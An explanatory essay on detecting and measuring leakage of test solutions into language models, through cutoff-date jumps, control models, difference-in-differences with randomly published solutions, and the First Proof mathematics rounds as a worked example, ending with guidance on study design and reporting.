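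The method requires an accurate cutoff date, and it measures leakage only near that date. It can also underestimate leakage, because crawlers may have collected few reports of the last outcomes before the cutoff, and because some outcomes are practically settled weeks before they become official. To estimate leakage on older questions, a tester has to guess how well the model would have done on them without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for GPT-4o on programming problems, the correction ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points, depending on the curve they used.

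A tester can estimate leakage across all the older questions by using a clean control model, whose cutoff comes before any of those questions, so it can't have learned the outcomes. The tester measures how much each model's error rises from the older to the newer questions, then subtracts the control's rise from the other model's. The control can be a worse forecaster overall, because a constant difference cancels out. But the estimate is valid only if both models' errors would rise by the same amount without leakage. A very weak control may be unable to use recent knowledge, so its error hardly rises and the better model's normal benefit from that knowledge looks like leakage.

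The remaining method can detect leakage but not measure it. The tester asks each question in several wordings and averages the forecasts. If the model has partly memorized the outcomes, its forecasts move in the right direction but not far enough, so high forecasts tend to be too low and low ones too high. The method cannot detect complete memorization, because that leaves no error to find. It also needs a correction for overconfidence, which produces the opposite pattern. On real data, the result depended on which correction the researchers used, so they treated it as only suggestive.

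### Planting leaks to test the methods

To see whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same ordinary text, mixed with news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's articles gave the outcomes. The other copy got the same articles with the outcomes removed, so both gained recent knowledge but only one could learn the answers. They randomly varied the number of articles per question from 0 to 64.

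Leakage had no detectable effect on questions without articles. A single article lowered the average squared error by about 0.01, and 64 articles lowered it by 0.063. The reduction was about 13 times as large for the hardest fifth of the questions as for the easiest fifth. The formula b · w(2 − w) fitted most groups of questions but overestimated the reduction for the hardest ones.

The jump method detected the planted leak. The model exposed to the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy. But the larger jump was about twice the actual benefit of the leak, which lowered the error by only 0.024 per question when the two copies were compared directly.

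Part of the excess arose because the answer was "no" in 83% of the planted articles, which made the model more inclined to say "no" to everything. This did little harm before the cutoff, when fewer than one in five answers were "yes", but more harm after it, when 36% were. The jump included this harm as well as the benefit of knowing the answers. A jump can therefore be good evidence of leakage without accurately measuring how much the leakage helped.

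Zhang and Stadie also reanalyzed the Hubble models, whose developers had put known numbers of copies of test questions into the pretraining data. For a model with 8 billion weights, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 4 copies by 7.5 points, 16 by about 21 and 256 by 40. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, 10 copies made almost no difference. The Hubble model was more than 20 times larger than theirs, and it only had to choose among given answers, which is easier to do from memory than writing out a solution.

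### What the methods found in leading models

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, comparing each with two other models that had later cutoffs. None had a significant jump at its own cutoff. They also compared five models against GPT-5, which served as a clean control, and found no significant leakage in any of the five.

These results are evidence only against large effects. The smallest difference the tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.111, depending on the model. The tests were sensitive enough to detect jumps as large as those in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, but several could have missed an effect as large as that of 64 planted articles.

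The choice of control also affected the results. With GPT-5 as the control, two of the five estimates, those for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7, were significantly negative, so GPT-5 was probably not a good match for those models. Replacing it with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055, as one would expect from a weak control, although neither figure differs significantly from zero.

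The one positive result for a recent model comes from Zhang and Stadie, who compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with ones that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the events took place, so the earlier forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's score relative to the older models' fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This probably reflects some leakage, but only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and similar comparisons produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff.

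The LiveCodeBench results are the most relevant to reasoning problems, because a program checks whether each answer is right. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, relative to models with cutoffs later than all the problems. Those models may have been trained on every solution, but their success rates should not change at GPT-4o's cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff, though this drop was no longer quite significant after adjusting for difficulty. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the other dates tested.

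The same test found no clear leakage in newer models. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, which would mean that access to solutions had made it much worse. It's more likely that the comparison models improved on the newer problems for other reasons. The same kind of error could produce a false estimate of +11.9 points, which would be much easier to believe.

### Comparing published and unpublished problems

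In a repeated test, a tester can compare groups of problems instead of comparing models. A control problem is one of matched type and difficulty whose solution stays unpublished throughout the study. Difference-in-differences is the change in one group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period:

leakage estimate = (published after − published before) − (control after − control before)

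Zhang and Stadie's comparison with a control model uses the same subtraction. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* applied this subtraction to the Pythia models' training examples and found that larger models memorized more and retained it longer.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for a hosted service tested before and after the solutions to half the problems were published.

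| Search | Problems | Before | After | Change | Leakage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Published | 40% | 70% | +30 | |
| On | Control | 42% | 60% | +18 | 12 points |
| Off | Published | 36% | 52% | +16 | |
| Off | Control | 37% | 50% | +13 | 3 points |

With search on, the score on the published problems rose from 40% to 70%. The control problems suggest that it would have reached 58% without publication, so leakage accounts for an estimated 12 of the 30 points.

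With search off, the estimate is only 3 points. If the tester has also turned memory off, this estimates training-time leakage. The remaining 9 points are what search added to the effect of publication, presumably because the model found the solutions online. Search by itself could have a larger effect, because finding a solution doesn't help a model that has already memorized it.

Search also raised the model's score on the control problems, by 5 points at the start and 10 points at the end. Nobody had published solutions to those problems, so this looks like a legitimate benefit, perhaps from finding useful theorems. The 18-point difference between the final scores on published problems with and without search therefore includes both this benefit and leakage.

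Solving L = w(1 − p₀) for w gives an estimate of how often the model used a published solution. With search on, the model would have failed 42% of the published problems without leakage, and leakage raised its score by 12 points, so it used the solution in roughly 29% of its attempts (12/42). With search off, the figure is about 6% (3/51). These estimates assume that the model was equally likely to use the solution on easy and hard problems.

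Both estimates need a margin of error. With 1,000 problems in each group and one answer per problem on each date, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. The estimate of 12 would then be clear evidence of leakage, while 3 could easily be chance. With 100 problems per group, the margin would be about 19 points, and even the larger estimate would prove little. (These margins treat all the answers as independent. Asking the same problems on both dates usually makes the real margins somewhat smaller.)

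### When the subtraction misleads

The method assumes that both groups would have improved by the same number of points if nobody had published solutions. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of research on the method, warns that researchers are often unsure whether the assumption holds.

The assumption can fail if the control problems are much harder than the published ones. Suppose a model gets better at reasoning and its odds of solving every problem double. On published problems it used to solve 40% of the time, its success rate rises to 57%, a gain of 17 points. On control problems it used to solve 10% of the time, the rate rises to only 18%, a gain of 8. The tester will find 9 points of "leakage" even if the model never saw a solution.

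Measuring the change in odds instead of percentage points would fix this example, but nobody knows in advance which scale is right. Roth and Sant'Anna showed in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) that the assumption holds on every scale only in special cases, mainly when the groups are effectively a random split or when scores wouldn't have changed over time anyway. This is a strong reason to choose at random which solutions to publish. In the invented example, both scales give estimates of about 12 and 3 points because the two groups started at nearly the same level.

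A ceiling effect can hide leakage because scores that start high have less room to rise. Suppose scores on the published problems had started at 80% and better reasoning alone would have raised them to 89%. With leakage, they reach 95%, a total gain of 15 points. If scores on the control problems rise from 42% to 60%, subtracting their gain from the published problems' gain gives 15 − 18, or −3 points, even though leakage added 6.

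Leaked controls make the estimate of leakage too low. If 6 of the 18 points the controls gained came from leaked solutions, the real leakage effect on the published problems would be 18 points instead of 12. The controls could leak if someone independently posts a solution or if the company trains on the tester's chats.

A published solution can also teach a method that works on the controls. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on a random half of 120 problems, and concludes that part of the effect of training can appear on problems outside the training data. In a repeated test, the subtraction would count this shared benefit as a real gain in ability, even though it comes from the published solution.

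### Can anyone refute a claim about reasoning?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if evidence could prove it wrong. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that claims about reasoning in language models fail this test because the training data are closed. If a company says its model discovered something, outsiders can't search the data to see whether the discovery was already there, perhaps in another language or in different words.

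Mossel adds that companies keep updating their models, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment. Reports often leave out failed attempts and the full conversation with the model, which makes it hard to know how much the people contributed. He wants developers and researchers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the finished model and the complete transcripts.

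Researchers still disagree about how the models reach their answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that they use "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's model reasons as a human would.

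Mossel's objection is weakest for famous open problems. An OpenAI model solved one of these, the unit distance problem, in May 2026. For the model to have found the solution in its training data, somebody would have had to write it down without specialists noticing. That is possible for one problem, but it becomes less plausible with each additional one a model solves.

The objection is stronger for ordinary puzzles, because similar ones may be common on the web. Controlled publication addresses part of it and doesn't require access to the training data. If the tester writes new problems and chooses at random which solutions to publish, older material on the web can raise scores, but on average it should raise them equally for problems with and without published solutions.

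This lets outsiders refute some claims. If the score on the control problems also rises by 18 points, and their solutions really stayed private, then the model didn't improve only because the solutions were published. A clear 12-point estimate would refute the claim that publication made no difference.

But the experiment can't show what produced the 18 points. The model may have become better at reasoning, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar puzzles. The result would also be consistent with Kambhampati's explanation, since a model could approximately retrieve methods for solving new problems. An average over many problems doesn't show why the model solved any particular one, and the experiment can't be run on a puzzle whose solution is already famous.

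It also can't show which page the model learned from. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that a model that has never seen the Harry Potter books can still know a lot about them from reviews and Wikipedia. Similarly, indirect leakage through a forum discussion wouldn't prove that the company used the tester's page.

To prove that a page was in the training data, the tester could hide a random string of characters on it, chosen from 1,000 possible strings. A model that wasn't trained on the page would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving that string a higher probability than the other 999. The string has to be meaningless so that nobody copies or discusses it. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide. The test shows only that the page was in the data,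 not that the solution on it helped.

Open training data would allow a more direct test. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment with OLMo 2 in which researchers inserted randomly chosen documents into one stage of training and trained an otherwise identical model without them. After post-training, 89% of the documents' measured effect remained. Repeating the experiment with worked solutions would measure both p₁ and p₀ for training-time leakage. Publishing the data wouldn't be enough for the largest models, though, because training another copy would be too expensive, as Zhang, Das and colleagues point out.

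## How should a repeated-problem study be set up?

The subtraction needs scores from before publication, both for problems that later get a public solution and for problems that don't. The tester therefore has to start while every solution is still private.

### New problems with sealed solutions

The tester begins by writing new problems and searching for earlier versions of them. Even specialists miss some. The eleven mathematicians behind First Proof released ten questions from their own unpublished research in February 2026, and three of the ten had closely related work online. The mathematicians later added comments to *First Proof* explaining that a rough sketch of a proof for question 1 was on Martin Hairer's homepage, and that question 9 extends a theorem its author had published in 2024. Tamara Kolda, who wrote question 10, found the main idea of the best AI answer in an older paper,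 but only by searching after she had read that answer.

The tester should also use models to search for existing solutions, since they are good at it. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that the people who wrote the problems for First Proof's second round tried their candidates on several models. The organizers then dropped two problems because published results nearly settled them. A problem with a related published result is still usable in a repeated test if that result was public all along, since it can help the model both before and after the tester posts the solution. A problem whose full solution is already public isn't usable, because the tester has nothing left to publish.

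Next, the tester writes out the solutions and scoring rules and seals them, to be able to prove later that neither was adjusted after the results came in. First Proof's organizers did this by posting encrypted answers together with the questions. It is simpler to post a hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Nobody can work backward from the string to the solution, but anyone who later receives the file can compute the string again and confirm that the contents haven't changed. If the solution is as short as "drive", the file also needs some random text, because otherwise people could hash likely answers until one matched.

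The tester then measures a baseline, which is each model's success rate on each problem before the solutions are published. Most of the problems should be ones that the models solve some of the time, because a problem that every model fails can reveal leakage but may hide a modest improvement in reasoning. First Proof's organizers instead looked for problems near or beyond the limits of current models. The baseline shouldn't include the runs used to pick the problems, to avoid bias from retesting failures.

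### Which solutions to publish, and when

A tester with 80 problems can sort them into 20 sets of four, with similar subjects and baseline scores within each set. In each set, the tester randomly assigns one solution to be published online in month 1, one in month 4 and one in month 7, and keeps the fourth private. The 20 problems with private solutions are controls throughout the study, and the others also serve as controls until their solutions are published.

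Staggering the solutions' publication dates helps identify the cause of a gain. A model released in month 9 with training data up to month 5 could have trained on the solutions from months 1 and 4, but not on those from month 7. If, with search off, it improves on the first two groups but improves no more on the month 7 group than on the controls, training-time leakage is a convincing explanation. If it improves equally on all four groups, the solutions probably weren't the reason.

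The solutions also have to be published where crawlers and search tools will find them. In Liu and colleagues' test, no service cited the self-hosted blog. A tester who used a similar blog might conclude that publication has no effect when the pages had never reached the models. A negative result would be more informative if the tester posted on an established site, checked that search engines list the page and recorded the number of copies.

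The first section defines the leakage effect by removing only the solution, so a strict comparison would publish the questions in both groups and the solutions in only one. But people may solve the public control questions and post their answers, which would spoil the controls. Keeping the control questions private avoids this, but the comparison then measures the combined effect of publishing the question and the solution. Private controls are probably still better for most studies, since Wang and colleagues found that retrieving a question without its answer did not consistently help. A larger study could add a third group with only the questions public.

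### Retesting on fixed dates

The tester should set the retest dates in advance, so that they can't stop as soon as the result looks interesting. One full week of testing every two or three months, plus a week after each major model release, would be enough. The tester should send published and control problems in random order in the same sessions, so that any change to the service affects both groups alike. The study also has to last long enough to include models trained after the solutions were published. GPT-5 came out about ten months after its training cutoff, so a study that ended three months after the last publication could miss most of the training-time leakage.

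Repeated testing can itself leak the control problems if the company trains on the chats. To check for this, the tester can pick some extra problems at random and hold them back until the final week. If the model does better on the repeatedly tested controls than on the held-back problems, the testing has probably affected the scores.

### Three systems, with and without search

The tester should give the same problems to an open-weight model running on their own computer, a dated snapshot hosted by a company, and the live product the public uses, because testing a single chatbot can't show where a change came from. In the table, "the gap" is the change in performance on published problems minus the change on control problems (the difference-in-differences).

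| System | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen open-weight model | Nothing should change, so a trend points to a fault in the study, such as a shift in grading | The gap measures search-time leakage, with the model held fixed |
| Dated hosted snapshot | A trend that the open-weight model doesn't share suggests a change in the service around the weights | The gap measures search-time leakage through the company's own search tool |
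| Live product | The gap measures training-time leakage, and the gain on controls shows how much the product improved otherwise | The gap measures the total leakage that a user would get |

The frozen open-weight model is the easiest safeguard. If its score with search off rises by seven points between March and June, and chance can't explain the rise, the tester should look for a mistake before believing a similar rise in ChatGPT's score. The tester has to keep the surrounding software fixed as well as the weights. With search on, even this model can improve on the control problems, because the search results get better or useful new pages appear.

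Open-weight models are weaker than the leading ones, so they are less useful as a control on hard problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists an entry built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 in its third round, in October 2026, and all of that entry's answers had major errors. A model that always scores zero can't be used to detect whether graders have become slightly more generous, so the problem set should include some problems that the frozen model can solve.

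To turn search off, the tester has to remove the search tool. First Proof's organizers told the model in one prompt to reason without the web, but a model may ignore such an instruction. If a product has no setting to disable search, the tester can at least save a list of the pages the model opened.

### First Proof as a working example

First Proof is an example of using sealed answers. The organizers posted the ten questions on February 5, 2026, and released their solutions on February 13, just before midnight Pacific time. Each solution was a proof of roughly five pages or less.

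On February 4 and 5, the organizers tried the questions on Gemini 3 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The best answers were correct only for questions 9 and 10, and both had closely related work in the literature. The correct answer to question 9 came from the prompt that discouraged searching, so if the 2024 paper helped, the model may have learned it in training. The sketch on Hairer's homepage didn't help with question 1, where ChatGPT cited it as though it were a detailed proof.

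OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight on February 14, one minute after the deadline. Nobody could have written ten proofs from the official solutions in that time. The company at first thought six of its attempts were probably right, but it later withdrew its claim about question 2, leaving questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

It is unclear how much of this the model did by itself. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful, asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. The model was also still in training that week. It solved questions 9 and 10 at the start, question 6 later, and question 4 two days after that. The official solutions were sealed the whole time, so they can't explain the improvement. More training, more attempts and the staff's suggestions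 could each explain it, and OpenAI didn't hold any of them fixed.

Google's entry had a cleaner procedure. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of an agent called Aletheia produced answers without human help, though people chose the better answer to each question. The team e-mailed the results to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, creating a dated record from before the release.

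The organizers didn't formally grade any entries in the first round. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later had at least three mathematicians judge each answer without knowing which system had produced it. They counted an answer as correct or incorrect only if all its judges agreed.

| Answers from | Early verdict | Blind panel |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' tests of public models | 2 correct | not graded |
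| OpenAI's internal model | 5 probably correct | 3 correct, 4 disputed, 3 incorrect |
| Google's Aletheia | 6 correct, one of them disputed | 5 correct, 1 disputed, 4 not attempted |

OpenAI and Google together seem to have solved up to eight of the ten problems, while public models solved three even with help from outside groups, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The organizers couldn't tell whether the companies had better models, better software around them or undisclosed human help.

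### The second and third rounds

For the second round, the organizers ran every system themselves. They accepted only public models, or software that calls public models, and gave each system one attempt at ten new problems, with 24 hours and no human input. The people who wrote the problems also described in advance how new and difficult their solutions were. Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 answers, which the organizers had labeled with animal names. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems, but none made real progress on a problem in metric geometry.

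The advance statements helped in interpreting the results. Richard Schwartz wrote that his problem about a band-shaped surface could take years for someone who didn't know his published proof of a related result, but that a good graduate student who knew the proof could solve the problem fairly quickly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting that proof, and several answers used its phrasing without citing it. Schwartz's new solution was private, so it hadn't leaked. But the answers are better evidence of the systems' ability to find and adapt a proof than of their ability to invent one.

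The third round, in October 2026, used ten more new problems. First Proof (2026) reported that the best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, each two more than its counterpart in the second round. The newer models may well be better, but two extra problems out of ten could easily be due to chance. The problems also changed, as the limit on the length of the human proof rose from about five pages in the first round to eight in the second and twelve in the third.

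### Why the seal protects only the first test

Once the organizers release their solutions, a model with search can look them up, so giving it the same questions is a different test. *First Proof* acknowledges that its questions "cannot be reused in the future". The organizers therefore write new questions for every round, which prevents leaks of the official solutions but leaves no fixed problems for a comparison over time.

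First Proof's material also appears in other work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a new test made from 16 of the second round's AI answers and the referees' comments on them. A future model could learn about the problems from that test without seeing First Proof's own pages.

Zhao and colleagues tested their RMA system on the first ten questions after the answers were public, so they had to keep the system from seeing the solutions. In February, the solutions were still sealed and nobody had to check for copies. RMA used Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data they date to August 2025, before the questions came out. A person checked every web page before RMA could use it and rejected any that revealed a solution. A blind panel judged eight of RMA's answers correct, compared with none from Claude Opus 4.6 by itself. The screening makes leakage an unlikely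 explanation for most of that gain, but readers have to trust that it caught every useful hint.

First Proof could have become a repeated-problem study if the organizers had prepared 20 questions, released ten at random and kept the other ten as controls for testing later models. But research questions are hard to keep private. Several of the second-round problems come from forthcoming papers, and mathematicians can't be expected to delay publication for a year for the sake of a study. Puzzles written for the study can stay private for as long as the tester likes.

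### What can go wrong during the study

Each test through a hosted service gives the company a copy of the problem. For their preliminary tests in the second round, First Proof's organizers used connections where the provider promised to keep no data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so they left it out and chose the problems without knowing whether it could already solve them. In a longer study, the tester has to choose at every retest between leaving out such a model and letting the company keep the problem. The open-weight model avoids this trade-off because the problem never has to leave the tester's computer.

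Account memory is easier to deal with, because the tester can use a fresh account or a programming interface without memory. Agents that can read files also need to be kept from reading earlier solutions. Zhao and colleagues blocked their system from the folders where they kept these, so that it couldn't copy one. The tester also shouldn't tell the model whether its answer was right.

Silent changes to a hosted model are harder to prevent, but the comparison with the frozen model and the control problems should reveal many of them. The tester should record the exact model name, the settings and the full reply each time. Spreading each period's runs evenly over a full week, as Tschisgale and Wulff advise, guards against daily or weekly cycles.

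Graders may be more generous to an answer if they know it comes from a newer model. The best protection is to save all the answers until the end, remove the dates and model names, and have the same people grade them in random order. Including some answers twice, without telling the graders, would show how consistent they are.

Grading can affect a score as much as a new model can. In the second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five problems right according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, and five according to First Proof's October comparison. Zhao and colleagues' panel passed only three. If the scores of three and five had been given to answers from different months, the difference would look like progress.

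The tester should also decide beforehand whether to rerun a problem after a technical error or count it as a failure. A system called ProofCouncil gave no answer to one second-round problem because its connection to OpenAI kept timing out. *ProofCouncil* (2026) leaves that problem out of most of its analysis, which is reasonable for studying how the system reasons. In a repeated test, though, leaving out timeouts could raise the score if hard problems take longer and time out more often.

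Publicity is a threat mainly because it attracts solvers. In Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organizers, said they had not expected so much activity. Sealing the official solution doesn't stop other people from posting theirs, and an AI company can now post many at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematics problems in October 2026 and said that 63% of the results were full solutions. If a tester was using a well-known open problem as a control, that release could have included a solution and made the problem unusable as a control.

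The tester should search regularly for published solutions to the control problems and record any that turn up. If a solution to a control appears, the main analysis should still count that problem as a control. Removing it could bias the comparison, because the controls that other people solve are probably the easier ones. Keeping it makes the estimate of leakage too low, but that error is more predictable, and the tester can run a second analysis without the problem.

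### How many runs for one problem?

Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, and the tester wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real (this is called 80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If a is the old success rate and b the new one, the number of runs needed in each period is approximately

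n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a = 0.60 and b = 0.75, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

So the tester needs about 150 independent runs before and 150 after. Asking three times every three hours for a week gives 168 runs. With only ten runs per period, the chance of detecting the rise would be roughly one in ten. A larger rise, such as from 20% to 50%, needs only about 36 runs per period.

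The runs are independent only if each one starts in a new chat and the service generates a new answer. If several answers match word for word, the service may be returning a stored reply.

Problems whose answers a program can check are much more practical for this kind of study, because grading proofs takes so much expert time. In the second round, 30 mathematicians met for two days to grade 39 answers, and at that rate 300 proofs would take about 460 days of expert time. Running the models would be a smaller obstacle, though the cost depends on the system. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the ten third-round problems cost $36, so 300 runs on one such problem would cost about $1,100. ProofCouncil's attempts at the same ten cost $1,888, so 300 runs would cost about $57,000.

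### Why more runs don't replace more problems

Three hundred runs on one problem can show that a model got better at it, but not that publishing the solution was the reason. Adding one control problem doesn't help much. Suppose the model improves by 15 points on the problem with the published solution and by 5 on the control, and the tester measures both changes almost perfectly. The model might have improved by different amounts on the two problems anyway. If the tester chose at random which solution to publish, there was a 50% chance of choosing the problem that would have improved more.

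With more problems, luck becomes a less plausible explanation. There are 20 ways to choose three problems out of six, so if the three published ones improve more than all three controls, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. With five published problems out of ten, it is 1 in 252. These odds depend only on the number of problems, so more runs don't change them.

The same limit applies to the size of the estimate. Let J be the number of problems in each group and n the number of runs per problem on each date. Let τ be the standard deviation of the changes that individual problems would show even without publication. If success rates are near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the leakage estimate is about

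1.96 × √[2(τ² + 0.5/n) / J]

More runs shrink only the 0.5/n, while more problems shrink everything. The table assumes that τ is 20 percentage points.

| Problems per group | Runs per problem on each date | Total answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 400 | ±26 points |
| 100 | 1 | 400 | ±20 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4,000 | ±19 points |
| 100 | 10 | 4,000 | ±8 points |

With 4,000 answers in total, using a hundred problems per group instead of ten cuts the margin of error by more than half. With only ten problems per group, even unlimited runs would leave a margin of about 18 points. A tester with a fixed budget should usually write more problems first, then add enough runs to get a reasonable estimate for each. If good problems are hard to write, as they were for First Proof, extra runs still help, but the result will apply mostly to those few problems.

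### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge the result:

- The full text of each problem, the date the tester wrote it, and any earlier versions that the searches turned up. Controls still in use can stay sealed until the study ends.
- The hash or encrypted copy of the solutions and scoring rules, with the date it went online.
- The method of the random draw, and the date, address and number of copies of each published solution.
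- The exact name of each model or product, the latest date given for any of its training data, and its settings, including the system prompt and thinking time.
- Whether search and memory were on, which pages the model opened, and what the company says about keeping and training on the chats.
- The date and time of every run, including failures, reruns and discarded answers.
- Any human help, and whether somebody chose the best of several answers.
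- Who graded the answers, whether they knew the dates or the models, and how often they disagreed.
- The number of right answers and total runs for each problem on each date, as well as the averages.
- The results for the frozen model, even if nothing changed.
- The estimated leakage effect, with a margin of error that accounts for differences between problems as well as between runs.
- Any public solution to a control problem, and the date it appeared.
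- Every departure from the original plan, with the reason and whether the tester had already seen the results.
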